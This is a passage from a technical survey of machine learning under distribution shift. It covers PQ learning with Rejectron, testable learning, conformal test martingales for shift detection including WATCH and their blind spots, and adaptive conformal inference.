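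The problem is harder when every training example is a "no". The interval must then fit between two neighbouring training examples, but it could be in any of the gaps. Rejecting all the gaps would prevent every error, but it would also reject almost every future familiar input, since few new numbers match old ones. With a deployment batch, the system can reject only the gaps that contain more than k of the new inputs and answer "no" everywhere else. It makes at most k errors on the batch, because the whole interval lies within one gap.

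With 1,000 training examples, 1,000 deployment inputs and k = 32, the system makes errors on at most 3.2% of the batch. At most 30 gaps can contain more than 32 of the new inputs. Each gap covers about a thousandth of P on average, so if the rejected gaps are of typical size, the false-alarm rate is about 3%. Lowering k reduces errors but increases false alarms. The two rates balance near 1/√n when k is close to √n.

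### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to any class of finite VC dimension with an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Fit a classifier h from the class C to the labelled training examples.
2. Among the classifiers in C that agree with h on every training example, find the rival that disagrees with h on the most deployment inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on no more than a share ε of the batch, stop. Otherwise, reject all inputs on which they disagree and return to step 2.

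Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. An ordinary training routine can find the rival if it receives an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training example, labeled as h labels it, and one copy of each remaining deployment input, given the opposite of h's label. A classifier that makes the fewest errors on this dataset agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it as often as possible on the new inputs.

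The algorithm stops only when no rival disagrees with h on accepted inputs that make up more than a share ε of the whole batch. The true function f is one of these rivals, because f and h both give the correct answer on every training example. So when the algorithm stops, the accepted inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the batch. The algorithm never has to identify f, because the stopping rule covers every possible rival.

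Rejectron rarely raises false alarms. It never rejects a training example, since h and every rival agree on all of them. The accepted set S is also fairly simple, because h and fewer than 1/ε rivals define it completely. A set this simple that contains all n training examples very probably contains most of P. The share of P outside it is at most about d/(εn), ignoring logarithms, where d is the VC dimension of C. Lowering ε reduces errors but raises this bound, and the two balance when ε is about √(d/n).

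The precise theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, err(Q) is at most 2ε* and rej(P) is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For d = 10, δ = 5% and a million examples of each kind, ε* is about 3.4%. The theorem then limits undetected errors to 6.8% of deployment inputs and false alarms to 3.4% of familiar ones. Without a shift, ordinary learning has a far lower error, about d/n. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a rate of √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. When an adversary picks the batch, the number of deployment inputs limits the rate in the same way, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples of both kinds.

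The guarantee also weakens quickly if no function in the class is perfect. Suppose the best function is wrong on a share η of both the old and the new data. Then no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8). If the best function is right 98% of the time, this floor is 5%, and Rejectron comes close to it.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, found that a different objective avoids the square root when some function in the class is perfect. They charge a fixed cost for each abstention, and choose the abstentions that minimise the worst total cost on the batch over all functions consistent with the training data. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs α, the expected cost per input is at most

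α × total variation distance + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

With d = 10 and a million examples, the last term is about 0.04%. If an abstention is penalized a tenth as much as an error and the distance is 0.2, the total is about 2%. This algorithm is less cautious than one that abstains whenever the training data do not determine the answer. That simpler rule can reject nearly everything even when P and Q are identical, as with the interval that had no positive examples.

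### The test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on images of eight lower-case letters, with 7,000 training examples of each. Half of each test batch was new lower-case letters. In one batch, the other half simulated a spammer. For each letter, the researchers found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed imperceptibly. In another batch, the other half was capital letters.

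They used a very simple method, related to Rejectron, that needs no labels to decide what to reject. They trained a model to tell training images from deployment images and rejected those it clearly identified as deployment images. With a suitable threshold, the false-alarm and error rates were low on each batch. For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns in advance when to abstain. Its error rate was 0.81% on the batch with capitals but 76.78% on the batch with repeated errors, where it rejected only 24% of the inputs.

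This experiment supports the argument about repetition well, but it is weaker evidence of practical performance. Half of each batch came from a single, easily recognised source of novelty. A realistic batch might contain small amounts of many kinds of novelty, and the simple method has no guarantee in that case.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole distribution

Rejectron relies on a training routine that always finds the best classifier in the class. For many simple classes, finding that classifier is NP-hard, so no fast routine is likely to exist. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for fast algorithms by changing the task. Like Rejectron, their TDS learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, but it accepts or rejects the new distribution as a whole. It must satisfy two conditions, each with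 probability at least 1 − δ. If it accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the new distribution (soundness). If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts (completeness).

One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k input features. The learner rejects if any moment of the deployment inputs differs noticeably from that of the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled data and uses its sign as the classifier. This works if the true function always lies between two polynomials that are close together on average over the training inputs. The moments determine the average squared gap between these polynomials, so if the moments match, the gap is also small on the new inputs, and the true function stays close to both polynomials on average.

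The method places no restriction on the deployment inputs, but it requires training inputs with a known, convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. It also takes longer than ordinary learning for some classes. For example, known algorithms for ordinary learning of convex regions take time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of dimensions, while Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner needs time exponential in the number of dimensions.

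A learner that may reject everything can also avoid mistakes by doing so, and the moment test can reject an entire batch because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by removing outliers. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the new inputs than on the old ones. Where that square is very large, nearly all the inputs are outliers, so the algorithm rejects that region and repeats the search. This gave TDS learners that accept small shifts, and the first fast PQ learners for several standard classes. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) introduced learners that accept even some large shifts if they are harmless. For one class, the test only checks whether unusually many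 new inputs lie near the boundary between the classifier's two answers. Because this test is separate from training, a hospital could run it on a model it bought.

### Neural networks, filters and sequences of decisions

The early TDS algorithms covered classifiers such as halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a single flat boundary. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks that output a number. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition. For general networks, the running time grows exponentially with the desired accuracy and even faster with the number of layers. These are the first such certificates for neural networks, but they do not cover the large networks that companies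 deploy.

In May 2026, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) also advanced PQ learning. Its algorithm fits a classifier, then separately filters the inputs labeled 1 and those labeled 0. Within each group, the filter searches for a polynomial that is much larger on average on the new inputs than on the old ones. Where this polynomial is very large, new inputs greatly outnumber old ones, so the filter rejects that region and searches again. Earlier filters ignored the classifier's labels. Using these labels makes it much faster to learn DNF formulas, which are rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)". If the training inputs are spread evenly over all combinations of features, the exponent in the running time now grows with the square of the logarithm of the formula's size, rather than with roughly the square root of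 the size.

This filter's error guarantee weakens when the training data are imperfect. One of its terms is the combined training error of the best available functions, divided by the permitted false-alarm rate. Suppose the function that does best on training and deployment data together errs on 0.2% of the training data, and so does the function that does best on the training data alone. Their errors add up to 0.4%, so with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, this term is 0.4% / 5% = 8%.

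Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting single inputs and rejecting a whole distribution are equally hard if the training inputs can have any distribution. When a TDS learner rejects, it has distinguished training data from deployment data, and their algorithm amplifies this weak signal until it can sort the inputs region by region. Even halfspaces are therefore hard to learn in the TDS setting without assumptions about the training inputs. A learner can avoid this obstacle for halfspaces if, before it sees the deployment data, it may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

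Each decision a robot or self-driving car makes affects the situations it faces later. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) adapted Rejectron to a learner that imitates an expert in a changed environment. The learner sees the expert's situations and actions in the old environment, but only the situations in the new one. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows the road but not the driver's steering commands. The learner should rarely stop in the old environment, and in the new one it should do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

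The SeqRejectron algorithm picks one policy to follow and a small group of others, called validators, all of which fit the demonstrations. It follows the chosen policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops. An exchangeability argument shows why a few validators are enough. If the algorithm draws K validators and the true expert's policy from the same distribution, each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen one. The chance that the expert's policy disagrees before any validator does is therefore at most 1/(K + 1). The algorithm does not know the expert's policy, so the full proof uses game theory to find a way of drawing validators that works whatever that policy is. Exchangeability comes from draws made inside the algorithm, so it is not an assumption about the world.

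For policies that always take the same action in the same situation, the stopping rate and the extra cost both shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, and neither depends directly on the length of the task. Goel and colleagues also tried a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander, with 30 labelled flights in still air and 30 unlabelled flights in wind. As they made the stopping rule less sensitive, the share of flights on which the system handed over control fell quickly to almost zero in still air, but much more slowly in wind. The method requires an expert who is already operating in the new environment, so it cannot prepare a system for conditions that nobody has yet handled.

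### What the guarantees still assume

All of these results need a link between the old correct answers and the new ones. PQ learning provides it by assuming that f stays the same, which rules out concept shift. Suppose that the correct answers follow f in one world, while in another they follow f in training but are reversed in deployment. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Each answer it gives in deployment is wrong in one of the two worlds, so in at least one of them it gets at least half of its accepted inputs wrong. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows for a related problem that more unlabelled inputs do not help, because they give a more precise description of the new inputs but no information about how to label them. Goldwasser and colleagues mention image filters that enforce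 a law. If the law changes, the correct answer for an identical image changes too.

Some versions allow the rule to change a little. Their guarantees depend on λ, the lowest total of training error and deployment error that any single function in the class achieves. No TDS learner can guarantee an error much smaller than λ. Stavropoulos (2026) removed another term from the error bound in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, but λ remains, and he notes that it generally cannot be estimated without deployment labels. A certificate that the error is at most λ plus 1% is therefore correct whether λ is 2% or 40%, and the user cannot tell which.

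The guarantees also assume that f, or something close to it, belongs to a known class of limited complexity. For a network whose VC dimension is one million, which is modest by current standards, Rejectron's theorem requires about 80 billion labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones to bring ε* down to 5%. A smaller class needs fewer examples but is less likely to contain f. Engineers can still run the algorithm with a neural network and an ordinary training routine, as the letter experiment did in simplified form. But if the routine fails to find the rival closest to f, the algorithm may stop while many errors remain.

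Another requirement is a large enough batch of inputs before the first answer. This is reasonable for a laboratory that analyses its scans overnight, or for a website that reviews the day's images and corrects earlier decisions, but a car that must decide whether to brake cannot wait for a thousand similar scenes.

Another version of this approach needs labels instead of a batch. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of i.i.d. inputs into which an attacker inserts any number of others. The learner predicts or abstains on each input, then sees the correct label. Abstaining on an inserted input is not penalized. If the learner does not know the clean distribution and the attacker plans all the insertions in advance, the best balance over T rounds is about √(dT) mistakes and as many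 needless abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) had earlier achieved a rate that grows as T^(3/4), and *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) had shown that √T is unavoidable even for some classes of VC dimension 1.

### Guarantees for the batch itself

PQ learning also assumes that future inputs come from the same Q as the batch. If engineers build the accepted set S from Monday's inputs and keep it for the rest of the week, the detector is again fixed. An attacker who finds an undetected error on Tuesday can repeat it until the engineers rebuild S from a new batch.

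Goldwasser and colleagues remove this assumption in a version that covers only the inputs in the batch. An adversary who knows the training data, f, h and the algorithm may replace any number of inputs with anything. Rejectron then chooses S. The error on the batch is still at most ε, for the same reason as before. If it were higher, f would have been a rival with more disagreements than the algorithm allows. This argument uses no probability, so the deployment inputs need not come from any distribution. They can depend on one another, change from minute to minute or consist of a single image repeated a thousand times.

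The limit on false alarms still depends on a probabilistic assumption. It covers only inputs that come from P and that the adversary has not altered, because these have the same distribution as the training examples. A calibrated threshold relies on the same condition for its false-alarm rate. If a new camera alters every image slightly, no unaltered inputs remain, and the limit does not apply to any of the images. The total variation distance may then be close to 1, which allows the system to reject the entire batch.

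How much Rejectron rejects depends on the class C. It accepts an altered image, however strange, if all the classifiers in C that fit the training data agree on its label. A model trained only to distinguish old images from new ones would reject that image. If C is rich, though, some classifiers that fit the training data will disagree with the others about almost any input far from that data. The low error rate then comes mainly from giving few answers, and people must handle the inputs that Rejectron rejects.

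These rejections may also mostly affect certain people. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial systems that classify gender from photographs and are much less accurate for dark-skinned faces, probably because the training images mostly showed light-skinned faces. A PQ learner might avoid these errors by abstaining on photographs of dark-skinned people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using it in such cases and recommend collecting more representative training data, or not using machine learning at all.

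## The view that the assumption can be tested while the system runs

Rejectron needs a batch of deployment inputs before it can answer any of them, and many systems cannot wait for one. A system that must answer immediately can instead rely on the assumption that the data have not changed and test it continually as inputs arrive. If the test raises an alarm, engineers can retrain the model, collect new calibration data or switch the system off. On this view, it is acceptable for abstention to depend on an assumption about the data, as long as someone finds out when the assumption fails.

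### Betting against exchangeability

The standard test is a conformal test martingale, which measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. For each new input, the test computes a conformal p-value, which is the rank of the input's score among all scores so far, as a fraction. The input then joins the pool used to rank later inputs. If the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank, regardless of how the earlier scores ranked, so the p-values are independent. With a random number to break ties and fill the gaps between ranks, they are also uniform (evenly spread between 0 and 1).

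The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Before each input, the gambler chooses a betting function f that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The input's p-value p then multiplies the gambler's wealth by f(p). If the data are exchangeable, the expected factor is 1, so the bet is fair and the gambler's wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value.

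One possible betting function is

f(p) = 0.5 × p^(−0.5).

The factor is above 1 when p is below 0.25 and falls to 0.5 when p is 1, so this gambler bets on strange inputs. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Two such p-values in a row turn a wealth of 1 into 5 and then 25, which is above the alarm level of 20 for α = 5%.

The alarm level comes from Ville's inequality. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that wealth starting at 1 ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, take α = 1/20 and suppose the gambler stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. Every bet is fair, so the expected wealth after any number of rounds is still 1. If the chance of having reached 20 by then is q, the expected wealth is at least 20q, so q is at most 1/20. This holds for any number of rounds, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is also at most 1/20.

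This protection over an unlimited period is the main attraction. If nothing changed, an engineer who ran a separate 5% test every day would have a 99% chance of at least one false result within 100 days, while the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and triggering a false alarm. The term "shift alarm" will refer to this kind of alarm, which concerns the whole stream of data, unlike a novelty detector's flag on a single input. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags one familiar input in 20 for as long as it runs.

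The guarantee holds for any betting strategy that uses only past p-values, but a poor strategy may win nothing when the data change. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) points out that a popular strategy, the Simple Jumper, has this weakness because it uses straight-line functions of the form 1 + ε(p − ½), which profit only if the average p-value moves away from ½. If the p-values bunch near both 0 and 1, their average can stay at ½ and these bets gain nothing. The paper adds curved betting functions that profit from changes in spread and other features.

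### Ignoring harmless change

A plain conformal test martingale can raise an alarm even when a shift makes the model's task easier. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, who are well represented in the training data and easier to predict, there is no reason to retrain. A shift to patients much older than those in the training data could be dangerous, as could a new microbe that is especially severe in children.

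Their system, WATCH, tries to adjust for covariate shift before it tests for other changes. It gives each calibration example a weight equal to the density of its input in the new data divided by its density in the old data. Suppose half of the calibration patients are under 40, but 80% of new patients are. Each younger calibration patient counts as 1.6 patients and each older one as 0.4. WATCH ranks the new score in this reweighted pool. If the weights are right and the correct answer for each input has not changed, the p-values are uniform again and the gambler can't expect to make money.

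WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs and measures each input's distance from its nearest neighbours in the earlier data. When this martingale's wealth passes a set level, WATCH starts to estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. The main martingale tests the model's prediction errors, so it needs the correct answer for each input soon after the prediction. If both martingales reach their alarm levels, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting. If only the main martingale does, the likely cause is a concept shift, such as the new microbe.

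Prinster and colleagues tested this on a US survey of medical spending, with a covariate shift after the 500th of 3,000 test examples. The model's prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and they still did after the shift. The plain martingale still raised an alarm on average over 200 runs. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept the 90% rate and raised no alarm. On CIFAR-10 images, the plain martingale reacted to a slight change in brightness that affected fewer than half of the images, while WATCH raised an alarm only at the highest severity, with 70% of the images altered.

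They also measured how quickly WATCH detected concept shifts, with the chance of a false shift alarm limited to 1%. WATCH needed an average of 116 examples on the medical data, 190 on bicycle rentals and 173 on superconductors. An earlier method that directly tracks how often prediction intervals fail needed 537, 603 and 803. The plain martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so the speed came from betting on p-values, while the weights prevented needless alarms.

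Using weights also adds assumptions. The guarantee holds only if the estimated weights are correct, so a poor estimate can cause an alarm by itself. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their original theorem, after a review with the AI model Claude Opus 5 led them to a gap in it. A counterexample with three observations shows that weighted p-values can each be uniform and still depend on one another. The corrected theorem requires that, given the values of the earlier examples, a new example not depend on their order. This condition holds in the covariate-shift setting that WATCH tests, so the correction did not affect the experiments.

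### Shifts that leave the p-values uniform

Exchangeable data give uniform p-values, but so can data that are not exchangeable. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructed a huge shift that no conformal test martingale can detect if it uses a particular, apparently ideal score.

The example has two variables, X and Y, which each start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of ½. A forecaster sees X and predicts Y. The score is the true pre-shift probability density of Y given X, which is the best possible basis for prediction. In one simulation, the means moved to (2, 2) after 10,000 examples, and the gambler's wealth rose above 10^255 over the next 10,000. In another, the means moved to (20, 10). The old and new data formed two separate clusters, but the p-values stayed uniform and the gambler's wealth fell.

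This happens because the score depends only on the prediction error. With these numbers, the best prediction of Y is X/2, so the error is Y − X/2. When the means move to (2, 2), the average error becomes 2 − 1 = 1, which is more than one standard deviation of the original errors. When they move to (20, 10), the average error is 10 − 10 = 0, as before. Any shift of the means along the line Y = X/2 leaves the distributions of errors and scores unchanged.

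Hallberg Szabadváry observes that this shift, which the test cannot detect, does not harm the predictions. The prediction intervals still contain Y at the guaranteed rate and are no wider than before. The test misses the shift because the p-values stay uniform, but uniform p-values also keep the predictions valid. The test therefore responds to the shifts that break the guarantee.

This is a good reply when the score includes the correct answer, as it does here. A model fitted to values of X near 0 might well fail at X = 20, but its errors would grow and the p-values would stop being uniform. But a novelty detector's score usually depends on the input alone. If novel inputs have the same distribution of scores as familiar ones, the p-values stay uniform even though the detector misses nearly all of the novelty, so the reply only addresses false alarms.

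In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (October 2026), Hallberg Szabadváry generalised the result and gave an example of this kind. For independent data, no martingale based on a given score can detect a shift that leaves the distribution of that score unchanged. The example used a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 92.6% accuracy. The score was the highest probability that the classifier gave to any digit, a common measure of novelty that needs no labels. For each digit in a test stream, Hallberg Szabadváry found the five handwritten letters with the closest scores and picked one at random. The gambler's wealth on this stream of letters was indistinguishable from its wealth on digits. A novelty detector with the same score would accept about 95% of these letters at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the classifier would label every one of them as a digit.

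These letters were deliberately selected, and an ordinary stream of letters made the gambler's wealth grow exponentially. A completely undetectable shift therefore seems unlikely without an attacker who knows the scoring function. A more common risk is that the scores reflect only part of a shift. The paper divides the difference between the old and new distributions into a part that changes the scores and a part that does not, and the gambler can profit only from the first. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show how this loss slows detection. If a score preserves only a tenth of the difference, even the best test based on it takes about ten times as long.

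The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an input is under the new distribution than under the old one, is the only score that loses no information about the shift. But computing it requires knowing the shift in advance. A practical alternative is to run separate tests on several scores. In the example with two variables, a score based on the distance from the old mean would detect the move to (20, 10) at once. To keep the total chance of a false shift alarm at 5%, ten tests would each need an alarm level of 200 instead of 20. For the gambler in the earlier example, two p-values of 0.01 would no longer be enough to raise an alarm, but four would. That is a modest increase in the evidence needed to cover ten kinds of change, though the tests may still miss other kinds.

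### When the scores were never exchangeable

Ville's inequality also assumes that the scores are exchangeable as long as nothing has changed. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in forecasting systems that keep learning after deployment. They ran three large forecasting models with fixed parameters on five public data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. At each step, a model forecast the next 96 values and a small adapter corrected the forecast using recent errors. A conformal test martingale monitored the same errors and triggered protective measures when it raised an alarm.

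The alarm went off in all 135 runs on unaltered data. The system's martingale differed from the textbook version in some details, so Han and colleagues also ran the textbook version on 180 sets of saved scores. It reached the alarm level in all 180. If the scores were exchangeable, Ville's inequality implies that it would reach that level in at most 9 sets on average.

Real data may contain real changes, so these alarms were not necessarily false. Han and colleagues therefore built a simulation in which nothing changed and the scoring rule was correct. When each set of 96 values had fresh random noise, the textbook martingale reached the alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on how it broke ties. It did so in 58 or 59 runs when consecutive sets were overlapping slices of a single noise sequence, as in real forecasting, and so shared 95 of their 96 values.

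Overlap makes p-values arrive in streaks, which the gambler can exploit. As an extreme case, suppose every p-value repeats 96 times and the gambler uses the function 0.5 × p^(−0.5). Any p-value below about 0.23 then turns a wealth of 1 into more than 20 within a single streak. The chance of a false shift alarm in the first streak alone is therefore about 23%, even though each p-value is individually uniform.

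Testing only every 96th forecast removes the overlap, and it restored the guarantee in the simulation with the correct scoring rule. On the real streams, it cut the share of test sequences that reached the alarm level from about 65% to about 4%. But it leaves the test with only one score in every 96 steps. Overlap was also not the only cause of the alarms. In another simulation, the scores rose slowly while the adapter's noise estimate was still settling, and this set off an alarm in every run. On the real data, the fixed models' errors set off alarms even without an adapter.

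Han and colleagues applied WATCH to the saved scores, but it did not solve the problem. It raised an alarm in all 180 cases, and in 141 of them before reweighting began. On three of the five streams, old and new inputs differed so much that the weighted calibration data were equivalent to about one example. Han and colleagues chose the input features and settings themselves, so other versions of WATCH might do better. But reweighting addresses a change in the inputs and cannot remove dependence between successive errors.

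The adapter also caused the opposite problem by hiding lasting changes from the test. Han and colleagues shifted all values after a certain point by a fixed amount. The adapter's errors jumped, but within 96 steps it had mostly adjusted to the shift, and on most streams its scores then fell below their level before the shift. The fixed model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their earlier level for at least 2,000 steps. A related detector that restarts its bets raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the fixed model's errors, and in none when it used the adapter's. It also raised no alarms in the same period of the 45 unaltered runs.

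A test that raises no alarm may be appropriate if the adapter has learned a real change and its forecasts are good again. It is dangerous if the new values come from a faulty sensor, because the adapter has learned the fault. A fixed copy of the model preserves the evidence of a change in both cases, but it does not show which has happened. Han and colleagues tried switching to the fixed model after an alarm. This reduced the error by about a third when the new values were corrupted, but when the change was real, it made the error 6.7 times as large as it would have been if the adapter had kept running.

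A mistaken response can do more damage than the shift. In the original system, an alarm triggered a reset that greatly increased the adapter's uncertainty about what it had learned, so it reacted more strongly to new errors. When the adapter received each set of correct values immediately, its forecasts went out of control in 60 of 450 runs with the reset, but in only one without it. A limit on false shift alarms is therefore most valuable when an alarm triggers an automatic response, but in this study the limit did not hold.

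### How late the alarm comes

Even when the premise holds and the shift is visible in the data, a conformal test needs time to detect it. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) found in simulations that conformal tests were about as fast as rival methods that had approximate knowledge of the distributions before and after the change. But Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the shift. So the test may take far longer to raise an alarm in a system that has worked well for a year than in one that started yesterday.

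The gambler with the function 0.5 × p^(−0.5) shows why. On exchangeable data, each bet is fair on average, but that average includes rare, very large wins, and typical wealth shrinks by about 18% per input. After 100 familiar inputs, it is about 4 billionths, and the gambler needs 14 p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach 20, instead of the two needed at the start. After 1,000 familiar inputs, the gambler needs 122.

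A gambler can avoid most of this loss by dividing the initial wealth among many accounts, each of which keeps its money until it starts betting at a different time. The total still starts at 1 and every bet is still fair, so Ville's inequality applies. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives later accounts smaller shares, which decline very slowly. The account that starts betting after 1,000 inputs has about 0.000014. With the same betting function, that account reaches 20 after nine p-values of 0.01.

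Adding each new input's score to the pool of earlier scores can also delay an alarm, because shifted inputs gradually make later ones look normal. A fixed calibration set prevents this, but its random errors affect every p-value, so the p-values are no longer independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, familiar inputs keep getting small p-values and the gambler wins without any shift. Liu and colleagues charge the gambler a fee on every bet to cover possible error in the calibration set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact probability of each possible next rank from the previous ranks, so that the bets allow for the dependence.

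Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that also charges a fee but has no separate accounts. They monitored how uncertain an image classifier was as it processed 8,000 clean photographs followed by badly corrupted ones. With 1,000 calibration images, the median detection delay was 51 images for their method and 245 for the earlier one.

No method can remove the delay altogether. If the chance of ever raising a false shift alarm must stay below α, the test has to spread this allowance over an unlimited future, so it must demand stronger evidence as time passes. For a shift after t inputs, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

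ln(t/α) / D,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one shifted input provides. Liu and colleagues prove that the growth with the logarithm of t is unavoidable, even for a test that knows both distributions. Consider the new camera that raised familiar scores by half a standard deviation. D is then 0.125, so with α = 5% and a shift after 4,000 inputs, the delay is about 90 inputs.

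An operator who accepts occasional false shift alarms can stop the detection delay from growing. If false alarms are 10,000 inputs apart on average, the shortest delay is roughly ln(10,000)/0.125, or 74 inputs, no matter when the shift comes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas achieve this rate for large samples with a version that restarts its bets at every input. Accepting false alarms is probably the better choice for a system that will run for years, if people investigate each alarm before anything irreversible happens.

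The effect of the delay depends on the shift. With the new camera, the detector's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%, so a delay of 90 inputs means about seven extra needless reviews. If the shift makes novel inputs look familiar, the system may give dozens of wrong answers before the test raises an alarm. Testing can limit how long a visible shift goes unnoticed, but when decisions are irreversible, each input still needs some protection of its own before that alarm.

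An alarm also doesn't establish that the detector's threshold is wrong. The threshold depends only on how familiar inputs score, but the test ranks familiar and novel inputs together, so a sudden increase in novel inputs can raise a shift alarm even if the detector flags every one of them correctly. Without an alarm, the data may still have changed, because the scores may not reflect the change or the test may not have enough evidence yet. Testing during deployment can therefore sometimes refute the assumption that the data are unchanged, but it can never confirm it.

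## The view that only outside feedback keeps a threshold valid

Tests on deployment scores can show that the data have changed, but not where the threshold should now be. Another view is that only outside information can determine this. Someone finds out afterwards whether the system was right, and the system adjusts its threshold accordingly. This approach needs no assumption about future data because it responds to errors whatever their cause. It works even for a concept shift, which unlabelled inputs do not reveal.

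### Correcting the level after each outcome

The simplest version is adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It applies to models that return a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A score measures how badly each candidate answer fits the model's prediction, and the set contains every candidate whose conformal p-value is above a level a. A low level gives large sets, and returning a very large set amounts to abstaining. With exchangeable data, the true answer falls outside the set with a probability of about a. When the data change, nobody knows which level gives the intended error rate, so the method adjusts the level after each outcome:

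aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the true answer was outside the set and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a target of 5%, each error lowers the level by 0.00475 and each success raises it by 0.00025, so one error cancels 19 successes.

The average error converges to the target because the level cannot wander far. If it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so an error is impossible and the level rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so an error is certain and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates gives

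aₜ₊₁ − a₁ = γ(αT − number of errors), with t = T.

Dividing by γT shows that the average error differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a₁ = 0.05, γ = 0.005 and T = 10,000, the limit is 0.955 / 50, or 1.9 percentage points. The argument involves no probability, so it holds for every sequence of data, including one that an adversary designs. The limit is small only when the sequence is long, and after 1,000 inputs it is still 19 points.

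The same rule can adjust a novelty detector's threshold. The detector flags an input when its p-value is at most aₜ, and after each familiar input, aₜ goes down if there was a false alarm and up if there was not. The false-alarm rate then converges to the target by the same proof. After the new camera raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12.6%, the rule with γ = 0.005 would on average bring it almost back to 5% after about 300 familiar inputs. But someone has to tell the system which inputs were familiar, including those it accepted. The rule also controls only one kind of error. An engineer could use it to control misses instead of false alarms, but a single threshold generally cannot meet separate targets for both.

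### What the average can hide

An average error rate of 5% can include a long run of errors. Suppose the level starts at 0.05 and the next 3,800 inputs cause no errors, which raises it to 1. The system can then make 211 errors in a row before the level drops below 0 and forces it to include every answer. Over all 4,011 inputs, the error rate is 5.3%, close to the target. The bound allows this case, but it is extreme, because the sets become nearly empty as the level approaches 1, and only remarkably easy inputs would avoid errors for so long.

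A larger step size shortens such runs and tightens the bound, but it also makes the level swing, so the sets alternate between too small and too large to be useful. In the extreme case, a system that returned every possible answer 19 times and then no answer once would have an error rate of exactly 5% without using the inputs at all.

Gibbs and Candès got much better results on real data. They predicted the daily volatility of share prices with a target error of 10% and measured the error rate over moving windows of 500 trading days. On the four stocks they show, the adaptive method's error rate varied no more than it would if the errors were random and independent. With a fixed level, the error rate strayed far from the target, for example on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose these four from 12 stocks because the fixed level clearly failed on them,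 but the adaptive method did well on all 12. However, a 500-day window can hide two weeks of constant failure, since ten failures in a row raise its error rate by at most two percentage points.

### People who label what the detector flags

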